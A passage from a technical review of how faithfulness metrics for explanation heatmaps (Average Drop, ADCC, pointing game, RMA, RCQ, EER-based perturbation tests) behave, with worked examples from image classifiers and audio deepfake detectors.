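| Same order, steeper | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.535 | 40.6% |
| Wrong order (CADB), nearly flat | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.835 | 7.2% |

The proportional and steep heatmaps would get identical perturbation curves. Proponents of keep-only tests can fairly call that a defect of the curves, since the steep map badly understates region B and its colours would mislead viewers. For example, in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) raised every score in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power of 1/8, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.56 and spreads the colour over most of the picture. A removal score stayed at 0.71 because the order of the heatmap scores hadn't changed.

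However, the heatmap with the wrong order gets the best result in the table, because it dims hardly anything, so the model loses hardly any evidence. The proportional map does worse because it correctly gives B and C less than full scores, which dims them.

Real networks don't respond to dimming in proportion either. A dog at half brightness is still recognisable, so a part with a low score may still provide most of the evidence it provides at full brightness. In audio, Grinberg and colleagues scaled the heatmap so that its highest score was 1, then multiplied the waveform by it. A score of 0.5 makes a moment about 6 decibels quieter and a score of 0.1 about 20 decibels quieter, so an artefact there may still be detectable. Their detector was trained on recordings scaled to the same peak level, and they scaled recordings this way in all their experiments. If the recording is scaled after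 the multiplication, a heatmap of 0.5 throughout gives back exactly the original recording.

A heatmap over the waveform has one score per moment, so it can only turn the whole sound up or down at each moment. L-MAC, a 2024 method by Paissan and colleagues, masks the spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency at each moment. This lets it keep a bird call while muting traffic noise that occurs at the same time.

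### The heatmap of all ones

If every score is 1, the product $x \odot h$ is $x$, so $o = y$. Average Drop is then 0 and Input Fidelity is 1, the best possible values, though the heatmap contains no information about the model. More generally, if brightening part of the input cannot lower the output, raising any score in any heatmap leaves Average Drop the same or improves it. Average Drop penalises a heatmap for leaving out influential regions but not for including irrelevant ones.

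Average Increase and Average Gain are both 0 for a map of ones, since the confidence never rises. But in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) found that changing one pixel is enough to get a high Average Increase. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They compared it with real methods from the Grad-CAM family on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On the VGG-16 network, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% and an Average Increase of 45.51%. The best real method, Score-CAM, had an Average Drop of 26.13% and an Average Increase of 24.75%.

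Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They write that it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but in their results Score-CAM did better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. The result is still damaging to the metrics. Blacking out a corner pixel changes the confidence only slightly and raises it nearly as often as it lowers it, but Average Increase counts every rise equally, however small.

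The size of the heatmap also affects comparisons between real methods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM. They had designed Grad-CAM++ to cover whole objects, and several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM covered only parts. Poppi and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 the average score in a Grad-CAM++ map was about 0.44, twice the 0.22 for Grad-CAM, so some of its advantage may come from leaving more of the picture visible. On Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower drop, but Grad-CAM had the higher Average Increase, 21.43% to 18.96%. On VGG-16, Score-CAM had both smaller maps and a lower drop than Grad-CAM++, so size doesn't explain every difference.

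### Adding coherence and complexity

Poppi and colleagues' remedy, Average DCC or ADCC, combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the total of the heatmap's scores as a share of the maximum, so it is 1 for a map of ones. Coherency compares the heatmap for the original image with the heatmap that the same method produces for the masked image. It is the Pearson correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean

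$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

with all three expressed as fractions. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one of its terms is, which is how ADCC catches Fake-CAM. The table gives the results for VGG-16 in percent.

| Method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
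| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Coherency doesn't expose Fake-CAM, because a map that ignores the image is the same before and after masking, so only the Complexity term penalises it. But a compact heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, and a network that recognises a kitchen from evidence all over the room needs a large one. The Complexity term can also determine which method scores best. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had the best ADCC (76.09%, against 75.38% for Score-CAM), even though its Average Drop was nearly four times as high as Score-CAM's. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) criticises both added terms and concludes that ADCC inherits their limitations.

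Domeniconi and colleagues found another way to exploit it. Their "HalfCAM" scores every pixel 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1, so it gives the network the whole picture at half brightness. Its complexity is 0.5 and its coherency is 1, so if the dimming doesn't lower the network's confidence, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about what Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-50 in Poppi and colleagues' study. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM got Average Drop and ADCC values comparable with those of real methods.

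Their replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but replaces Average Drop with a removal score, the gap between negative and positive perturbation. HalfCAM gets a low removal score because a flat map gives no useful order for removal. To compare the metrics, they trained networks to recognise geometric shapes on busy backgrounds, where only the shape indicated the class. Average Drop correlated least with how well a heatmap matched the shape, and ARCC correlated most. Many of the shapes were very small, which favours any metric that rewards compact maps. On a second artificial dataset, of birds, ARCC did no better than its removal score alone, and Average Drop again correlated least.

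### Average Gain and methods that optimise the score

Zhang and colleagues proposed Average Gain as a different defence against Fake-CAM, one that doesn't penalise large heatmaps. A heatmap that leaves the input almost unchanged cannot raise the model's confidence by much, and on ResNet50 Fake-CAM's Average Gain was only 1.6%, against 26.6% for Score-CAM.

Average Gain also gives higher scores to heatmaps that make the model more confident than it was on the full image. If a model gives "dog" a confidence of 0.6 because there is also a cat in the picture, hiding the cat may raise it to 0.95, which counts as a large gain. But the original 0.6 depended on the cat too. Average Gain therefore gives higher scores to maps that isolate the evidence for a class than to maps that account for the model's original output.

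Zhang and colleagues' Opti-CAM adjusts the weights of the feature maps separately for each image until the masked image gets the highest possible score for the class. It reached an Average Gain of 68.8% on ResNet50 and an Average Drop of 1.5%. Opti-CAM optimises nearly the same quantity that the metric measures, so its lead is weak evidence of faithfulness, as with RISE on the removal tests. Score-CAM has a milder form of the same advantage, because it weights each feature map by the change in confidence when the image is multiplied by that map. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) explicitly searches for formulas that produce the best value of a chosen metric, such as Average Drop.

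L-MAC likewise trains a network to produce masks that keep the classifier confident. On environmental sounds with added noise, it had an Average Drop of 1.15%, against 10.11% for Grad-CAM. One setting of an older audio method had a drop of 3.21% but preserved the predicted class for only 2% of the recordings. These last two figures are hard to reconcile with the formulas, since a confident classifier doesn't change its answer after losing 3% of its confidence. This is a reason for caution about the whole Average Drop column.

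Zhang and colleagues also tried the hand-drawn box around the object as the heatmap. On VGG16, keeping only the inside of the box gave an Average Drop of 67.2%, while keeping only the outside gave 44.0%. They conclude that the network relies on context as well as the object. The unfamiliar black areas may also cause part of the drop.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ in whether they correct for the size of the heatmap. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) describes Average Drop as insufficient on its own and uses ADCC. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for sharpening a network's feature maps, reports Average Drop and Average Gain alongside ADCC. Grinberg and colleagues (2025) report all four keep-only scores without a complexity or coherency term, though they also run perturbation tests. These papers are too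 few to show how common each practice is, but uncorrected scores were still in use four years after Fake-CAM.

Papers that report "Average Drop" do not all calculate it the same way. *FeatUp* (2024) keeps the half of the image with the highest scores and blurs the rest. Every heatmap then leaves the same area intact, so a map of ones gains no advantage from covering the whole image, but the magnitudes of the scores no longer matter beyond their ranking. Domeniconi and colleagues print a formula that divides by the confidence after masking, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 100%, instead of the 50% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues give for the same case.

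### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text explanation

Researchers who explain text classifiers use a closely related pair of scores. An explanation selects some of the words, $r$, from a text $x$, and the scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the selected words alone preserve the output. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the output falls without them. Average Drop is the sufficiency score with negative values set to zero, divided by the original confidence, except that a heatmap dims parts of an image while a text explanation keeps or deletes whole words.

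The counterparts of comprehensiveness for images and sound use the inverted mask $1 - h$ instead of $h$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses one called Average Drop in Deletion, and Paissan and colleagues measure the same kind of drop in the classifier's raw score. These scores detect omissions that keep-only scores miss. In the ear-or-tail example, marking only the ear gives perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness.

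The map of ones still does well on both scores, because selecting the whole text preserves the output exactly and removing the whole text leaves the model nothing to work with. Preventing this requires either making every explanation select the same number of words or adding a separate penalty for size to the metric.

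## The case for known regions: agreement with coarse ground truth

Some datasets give the location of the evidence, so researchers can check directly whether a heatmap marks it. Removal and keep-only tests don't check this. Suppose a detector correctly labels a recording as synthetic because one second of an otherwise genuine sentence is fake. A good heatmap should presumably mark that second, but a perturbation curve doesn't show whether it does.

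Grinberg and colleagues added a comparison with known regions to their tests of audio heatmaps because their perturbation and keep-only scores use one label for the whole recording, and so don't evaluate how well a heatmap locates artefacts. They used PartialSpoof, a dataset from *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022), in which genuine utterances contain short synthetic segments at known positions.

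For images, the regions often come from human annotators. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains eight image datasets with known regions, including lung scans with nodules outlined by radiologists, security X-rays with boxes around prohibited items, and photographs of pets with masks that separate the animal from the background.

The comparison also leaves the input unchanged. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes this as an advantage over removal tests, which may give the model images unlike those it was trained on.

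### Five ways to measure agreement

The **pointing game** checks whether the highest-scored part of the input lies inside the known region. A method's score is the share of inputs that pass this check.

**Intersection over union** (IoU) compares two areas. The tester chooses a threshold, takes the set $B$ of parts that score above it, and compares it with the set $T$ of parts in the known region:

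$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B \cup T|}$$

Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may use only part of it. They proposed two measures that need no threshold. **Relevance Mass Accuracy** (RMA) is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the region. **Relevance Rank Accuracy** (RRA) takes as many of the top-scored parts as the region contains, and gives the share of them that lie inside it:

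$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} h_i}{\sum_{i} h_i}, \qquad \mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_K \cap T|}{K}, \quad K = |T|$$

where $h_i$ is the score of part $i$, which must not be negative.

**Relative Contribution Quantification** (RCQ) comes from work on audio, *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024). It compares the average score of one category of moments, $S_c$, with the average over all moments, $S_{\text{all}}$:

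$$\mathrm{RCQ}_c = 100 \cdot \frac{S_c - S_{\text{all}}}{S_{\text{all}}}$$

Grinberg and colleagues extended it to any set of categories, such as vowels and consonants or real and fake stretches. They first scale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then take the averages over all moments of all recordings together.

### An example with ten segments

Suppose a recording has ten segments of equal length, segments 3 to 6 are fake, and the heatmap gives these scores:

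| Segment | 1 | 2 | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.2** | **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 3.0, of which 1.7 lies in the fake stretch, so the RMA is 0.57. The four highest scores belong to segments 7, 3, 4 and 5, and all but segment 7 are fake, so the RRA is 0.75. The heatmap fails the pointing game because its highest score is in segment 7. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks segments 3, 4 and 7, which gives an IoU of 2/5 = 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 adds segment 5 and raises the IoU to 0.60. The average score is 0.425 in the fake stretch and 0.3 overall, so the RCQ of the fake stretch is +42%.

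A flat heatmap, which gives every segment the same score, contains no information about the model. Its RMA is still 0.40, because the fake stretch makes up 40% of the recording. If ties are broken at random, its average RRA is also 0.40, and it succeeds in the pointing game 40% of the time. If every segment passes the threshold, its IoU is 0.40, which is higher than the average of 0.27 from picking four segments at random. Of the five measures, only RCQ gives the flat heatmap a score of zero.

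RMA therefore has to be read against the region's share of the input. An RMA of 0.57 would be excellent for a region that covers 5% of the input, and worse than a flat map for one that covers 70%. For a single recording, RCQ makes this correction automatically. If $p$ is the region's share, then

$$\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{region}} = 100\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMA}}{p} - 1\right)$$

With only two categories, the RCQ values inside and outside the region always balance, in the sense that $p\,\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{out}} = 0$. In the example, the values are +41.7% and −27.8%. A reader can therefore calculate the region's share from the two values even if a paper doesn't give it:

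$$p = \frac{-\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{out}}}{\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{in}} - \mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{out}}}$$

This still works if the paper divided both values by the same number. The first value and the share determine the second value, so it adds no evidence about the heatmap.

In photographs, an uninformative heatmap can score higher than the region's share of the image, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. A central blob is therefore a fairer control than a flat map.

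Extreme scores also affect RMA more than RRA. A few very high scores outside the region can sharply lower the RMA, but they take up only a few places in the ranking used for RRA. Squaring all the scores in the example leaves the RRA at 0.75 and lowers the RMA from 0.57 to 0.55, because segment 7 gains weight. Arras and colleagues mostly got their best RMA values by summing squared scores across the three colour channels. How the channels are combined therefore affects the result before any methods are compared.

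### Why the ground truth is coarse

Grinberg and colleagues call the fake stretches in PartialSpoof "coarse" ground truth. The labels mark which moments are synthetic, but the detector may react to one faulty consonant within a fake stretch, or to a narrow band of frequencies that time labels can't isolate. A box around an object in an image is coarser still, because its corners contain background.

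A region also stays the same when the question changes. Elisha and colleagues distinguish between asking why a network answered "husky" and asking why it answered "dog". Fur pattern or blue eyes may matter for the first question and general dog features for the second, but the animal's outline is the same for both. A heatmap limited to the eyes could answer the first question perfectly, and it would have an RMA of 1 but a low IoU.

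### Ground truth by design

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the task themselves. Arras and colleagues used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids on a grey surface. They made 10,000 new images, each with three to ten randomly placed objects. The program that generates a scene records where every object is, and each question is a short program, so the software can work out which objects the answer depends on. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the known region is the pixels of that sphere.

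Arras and colleagues' main set has 39,761 such questions about a single object, and the network they examined answered 98.2% of them correctly. Since the background is the same everywhere and objects come in eight colours, a network could hardly name an object's colour this reliably without using the object. They also found that heatmaps score about as well on colour questions as on the others, and they take this as confirmation that the network uses the right object. That argument is partly circular because it relies on the heatmaps under test.

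The table shows results for some of the methods compared. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, and Guided Backpropagation drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

| Method | RMA, target object | RRA, target object | RMA, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
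| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column counts any object as correct. Integrated Gradients puts almost all of its score on objects, but a larger share falls on the wrong objects than with LRP. Grad-CAM puts two thirds of its score on the empty background, which by design carries no information.

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that did best on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the usual black reference image and needed a grey one to reach 0.71. Samek was also one of the developers of LRP, which again came first. On questions about large objects, the gradient's RMA rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.29. Arras and colleagues take this as a sign that easier questions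 give better heatmaps, but a larger object also raises the score of a flat map.

Even here, the correct region depends partly on judgement. The masks leave out shadows, although a shadow could reveal an object's shape. For 100,000 more complex questions, such as how many objects share some property with another, Arras and colleagues found no single way to define the relevant objects, so they made several masks for each question. LRP's RMA ranged from 0.82 on the narrowest mask to 0.96 on the mask of all objects.

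A much simpler task shows that there can be two correct heatmaps. In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) coloured some of the patches in a 3 × 3 grid red and the rest in six other colours, then trained a vision transformer to count the red ones, which it did without error. It could count the red patches directly, or count the others and subtract from nine, so Nalmpantis and colleagues accept either set as faithful. If a tester used the red patches as the known region, a heatmap of the other patches would have an RMA of 0, even if the network did count by subtraction.

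A network could also, for example, count red patches in the left column and subtract the other colours elsewhere. Nalmpantis and colleagues report that only their own method gave a faithful map for every grid, while Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Chefer and colleagues' method sometimes failed. They trained their method to find the smallest set of patches that preserves the output, which is nearly the property the task tests for.

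### When the model uses something outside the region

The main objection, which Jacovi and Goldberg also make to human annotations, is that a model may not use the evidence it should. The COVID-19 heatmap that faithfully highlighted the side markers would have scored badly against an outline of the lungs, while one that covered the lungs would have scored well despite concealing the network's use of the markers. Samek and colleagues warned in 2015 that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask.

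Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach and label an empty green landscape a "herd of sheep". They therefore consider object location an unreliable test on real photographs, and built their own scenes instead.

How a dataset was put together can make the problem worse. In *Saliency-Bench*, the scans of pancreatic tumours come from one collection and the normal scans from another. A network could learn to tell the two collections apart, as the COVID-19 network did, and a faithful heatmap would then mark whatever distinguishes them. This is less likely with the lung-nodule set, because its negative images show nodule-free tissue from around the annotated areas. Zhang and colleagues report agreement with the regions as "alignment", separately from faithfulness.

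### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter and colleagues tested whether the two go together when a change in training improves localisation. They studied explanation regularisation, which adds a requirement about the heatmaps to a network's training objective. Their example was Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which requires the heatmap of a flipped or cropped image to match the original heatmap after the same flip or crop.

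For an image $x_i$, a transformation $T_i$ and heatmaps $g$, the additional loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. The numerator is large when the two heatmaps of the same image agree. The denominator compares the first heatmap with those of the other images in the batch, so producing the same map for every image doesn't reduce the loss. Akter and colleagues added this term to the usual classification loss with a weight of 0.25. Nothing in it refers to tumours or to where they are.

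Akter and colleagues used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with three types of tumour that experienced radiologists had outlined. They trained a ResNet-50 network with and without CGC. They divided the patients into five groups and used each group once as the test set, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They measured localisation, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), which removes whole regions in order of their average score. For IROF, they used 70 regions per image, and higher values are better.

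| Measure | Without CGC | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| RMA | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved with CGC for all three types of tumour. Among the removal measures, insertion was better for the network with CGC, deletion was better for the one without it, and IROF was the same for both. The removal results also varied by tumour type, with insertion getting worse and IROF better for meningiomas, and the reverse for gliomas. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localisation should not count as a gain in faithfulness, and recommend reporting the two separately.

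The study supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the maps became less faithful. The deletion areas differ by 0.05, and each had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five groups of patients. The results come from one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed. CGC also changes the network itself, so the new network may really rely more on the tumour. In that case, the better localisation would accurately describe a different model. Akter and colleagues don't report how much of the image the tumours occupy, so it is unclear how far an RMA of 18% exceeds that of a flat map.

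### Data in which only the region differs

Proponents can reply that the objection depends on the data. If two classes of input are identical outside the known region, a model can only tell them apart by using the region. Any score the heatmap assigns outside the region is then an error, and agreement with the region becomes evidence of faithfulness. The heatmap could still misplace scores within the region, since the model may use only some of the differences there.

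Spliced audio seems to meet this condition because everything around the fake segment is genuine speech, but joining two recordings leaves traces. *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals* (2024) describes an attempt to hide these traces by overlapping and blending the two sides of each join. Longer overlaps made them harder to detect, but the area under the ROC curve never fell below 88.99% (chance is 50%). Filtering out frequencies below 100 Hz did hide the traces.

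*How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* used Grad-CAM and RCQ to examine detectors trained on partly fake recordings, and found that they focus on the joins between real and fake speech. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, repeated the analysis on PartialSpoof and again found the highest RCQ at the joins. Both results depend on Grad-CAM, whose own faithfulness is in question.

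In the ten-segment example, the joins lie between segments 2 and 3 and between segments 6 and 7. If a detector uses only the joins, a faithful heatmap might mark segments 2, 3, 6 and 7 equally. Its RMA and RRA would both be 0.50, only slightly above the 0.40 of a flat map. RCQ can avoid this problem if the tester puts the four segments at the joins in a separate category. That category would score +150%, and segments 4 and 5 would score −100%.

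The problem is smaller for detectors trained on entirely fake recordings, which contain no splices between real and fake speech to learn from. According to the 2024 study, such detectors focus on other things. But a detector might also respond to a mismatch between the fake segment and its surroundings, such as a change in background noise. Part of that evidence lies in the genuine speech, so a faithful heatmap could mark both the fake segment and the genuine speech around it.

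### Finer regions from paired recordings

A second paper by the same group, *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), uses pairs of genuine and vocoded recordings instead of splices. A vocoder is a program that turns a compact description of speech, such as a spectrogram, back into sound. Running a genuine recording through one gives a fake with the same speaker, words and timing, so the two differ only in the artefacts that the vocoder introduces.

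They compared the spectrograms of the two recordings, $M_s$ for the fake and $M_b$ for the genuine one, after smoothing both with a filter $G$:

$$\text{Mask} = \frac{|G(M_s) - G(M_b)|}{|G(M_b)|} > \tau$$

Dividing by the genuine spectrogram stops the louder low frequencies from dominating. The threshold $\tau$ keeps the 5% of cells with the largest relative differences. The result locates artefacts in both time and frequency, which the labels in PartialSpoof can't do.

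Grinberg and colleagues then trained two diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, to predict these masks. SpecSegDiff receives only the spectrogram of the fake recording, while ADDSegDiff receives the internal activations of a detector. The table compares them with three existing methods on two collections of vocoded speech, VocV4 and LibriSeVoc. F1, another measure of overlap, equals RRA when the heatmap and the mask mark the same number of cells.

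| Method | F1, VocV4 | F1, LibriSeVoc | Average Drop, VocV4 | Average Drop, LibriSeVoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 6.5% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| GradientSHAP | 7.3% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 81.2% |
| AttnLRP | 8.3% | 4.2% | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| ADDSegDiff | 45.7% | 49.7% | 68.3% | 85.1% |
| SpecSegDiff | 55.3% | 49.3% | – | – |

Since the mask covers 5% of the cells, marking 5% at random would give an average F1 of 5%. Grinberg and colleagues binarised their example heatmaps at 5%. If they also did so when computing the F1 scores, the three existing methods were slightly better than chance on VocV4, and two of them were slightly worse on LibriSeVoc. These methods also gave similar maps for two fakes made from the same recording with different vocoders, though the artefacts were in different places. Grinberg and colleagues infer that the maps reflect the recording's content rather than the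 vocoder's artefacts.

Another possible explanation is that the detector doesn't use the largest differences. A small, consistent artefact may be easier to learn than a large, irregular one. The masks also leave out differences in phase (the timing of the sound waves), which are available to the detector because it works on the raw waveform. Pairing removes the differences that have nothing to do with faking, but it can't show which of the remaining ones the detector relies on.

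The Average Drop figures test this more directly. To calculate them, Grinberg and colleagues kept the fake sound where the heatmap marked it and put the genuine recording everywhere else, so the detector always received something close to real speech. On VocV4, ADDSegDiff had the lowest drop, but the detector still lost about two thirds of its confidence that the recording was fake. On LibriSeVoc, GradientSHAP had a lower drop than ADDSegDiff, though its overlap with the masks was near chance. Average Drop's bias towards large heatmaps may have helped GradientSHAP.

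Grinberg and colleagues suggest that if ADDSegDiff's maps match the masks, the detector's activations use those artefacts for its decision. The match shows only that the activations contain enough information to locate the artefacts, and the detector's last layers could still leave that information unused. SpecSegDiff shows most clearly that accurate localisation differs from faithfulness. It has the highest F1 on VocV4 but takes no input from the detector, so replacing the detector would leave its heatmaps and F1 unchanged.

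## The case for a majority vote: a study of audio deepfake detection

Every kind of metric described so far gives good scores to some heatmaps that explain little or nothing about the model, but a heatmap that scores well on one metric for a bad reason often fails on another. A map of ones gets a perfect Average Drop but has no advantage in a perturbation test, because it does not rank the parts of the input. On CIFAR-10, LRP came second of nine methods in the negative test and last in the positive one.

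Combining metrics helps because each one measures only one aspect of faithfulness: whether the model's prediction depends on the top-ranked parts of the input, whether it holds without the bottom-ranked parts, or whether the heatmap marks a region known to contain evidence. A method that comes first on most of the metrics is unlikely to owe its lead to a flaw in any single one, so it is the safest choice when nobody knows the correct heatmap.

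A majority vote also removes the need for a common scale. Averaging an error rate, a loss of confidence and a degree of overlap makes little sense, but each metric ranks the methods, and the vote uses only each metric's top-ranked method.

In their January 2025 study of an audio deepfake detector, Grinberg and colleagues chose a method by majority vote. They mention the vote in one sentence and offer no general defence of it, so the study illustrates the practice but does not test it.

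### The detector and the four explanation methods

The detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, has two parts. Wav2Vec2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech, compresses the waveform with convolutional layers and passes the result through a transformer. AASIST, a smaller classifier, turns the transformer's output into a score for the whole recording.

Grinberg and colleagues used the trained version that its developers had published. Its equal error rate was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of fairly clean recordings similar to its training data. The rate was 10.8% on In-the-Wild, which has more realistic acoustic conditions and newer faking methods, and 6.6% on PartialSpoof, whose recordings are partly fake.

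The study compared Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and its own method, GATR (Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy). It set negative scores from the two SHAP methods to zero, so no heatmap contained negative values.

The study applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer before the transformer, so the gradient had to travel back through AASIST and every transformer layer. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* warns that class information can become diluted over so many layers, and its detector uses a simplified classifier partly for that reason. A poor result for Grad-CAM in this comparison may therefore reflect the choice of layer.

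GATR adapts GAE, the 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues. Both keep a table $R$ of how much each token draws on every other token. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each transformer layer $i$ updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_i R, \qquad \bar{A}_i = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_i \odot A_i)^+\big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the layer's attention matrix, $\nabla A_i$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, the plus sign drops negative products, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the attention heads. In image transformers, GAE reads the heatmap from one row of $R$, which belongs to a special token that the network uses for classification. Wav2Vec2-AASIST has no such token, so GATR takes a weighted average of all the rows:

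$$r = \frac{\sum_t W_t R_t}{\sum_t W_t}, \qquad W_t = \big\lVert \big(\mathbb{E}_h[\nabla A_N]\big)_t \big\rVert_2$$

where $A_N$ is the attention matrix of the last layer. A token gets a large weight if changes in its attention would strongly affect the class score. Grinberg and colleagues subtract the identity matrix from $R$ before averaging, because the entries it puts on the diagonal are much larger than the rest. Finally, they stretch the result to the length of the waveform.

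### Speech or silence

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP had given conflicting results on whether speech mattered in one genuine recording, so Grinberg and colleagues checked whether the methods also differed across all of ASVspoof 2019. They used a voice activity detector to label every moment as speech or non-speech and computed the RCQ of each category.

The explanation methods still disagreed. Grad-CAM gave more importance to speech than to non-speech for both genuine and fake recordings, while DeepSHAP gave more to non-speech. Earlier studies of such detectors had also reported both results. The answer to whether this detector relies on speech therefore depended on the choice of explanation method.

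### Using the equal error rate in a perturbation test

A detector gives each recording a score, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. If a high score means "genuine", the two kinds of error at threshold $\tau$ are

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \text{share of fakes scoring at least } \tau, \qquad \mathrm{FRR}(\tau) = \text{share of genuine recordings scoring below } \tau$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate (FAR) and raises the false rejection rate (FRR). The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random scores give about 50%.

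For example, suppose five genuine recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five fakes score 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector rejects one genuine recording and accepts one fake, so the EER is 20%.

In both perturbation tests, Grinberg and colleagues replaced 10% to 90% of each recording's moments with noise and computed the EER at each level. Because the EER is an error rate, a large area under its curve is good in the positive test and bad in the negative one.

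The replacement was Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and the same variance as the recording. Noise was chosen over silence because the detector was trained partly on recordings with added noise, so noisy stretches should be closer to its training data than stretches of zeros.

The heatmaps were for the true class, so the positive test removes the moments that most support "genuine" from genuine recordings and the moments that most support "fake" from fakes. This should move the two groups of scores closer together, which raises the EER.

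Shifting every recording's score by the same amount leaves the EER unchanged. Adding 0.5 to all ten scores in the example keeps it at 20%, because the best threshold moves up by the same amount. But with the old threshold of 0.35, the detector would accept every fake. *WeDefense* notes that researchers on fake audio have long favoured the EER because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a more recent challenge, chose a cost-based measure as the main one and also encouraged measures that penalise scores that are systematically too high or too low.

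Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) report a real case of such a shift in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* They trained a detector that also ends in AASIST but uses a different speech network, WavLM. They then replaced its internal representation of every silent frame with a blend of 10% of the original and 90% of the average for silence in genuine recordings. The EER on ASVspoof 5 rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but at the original threshold the detector accepted 99.99% of the fakes.

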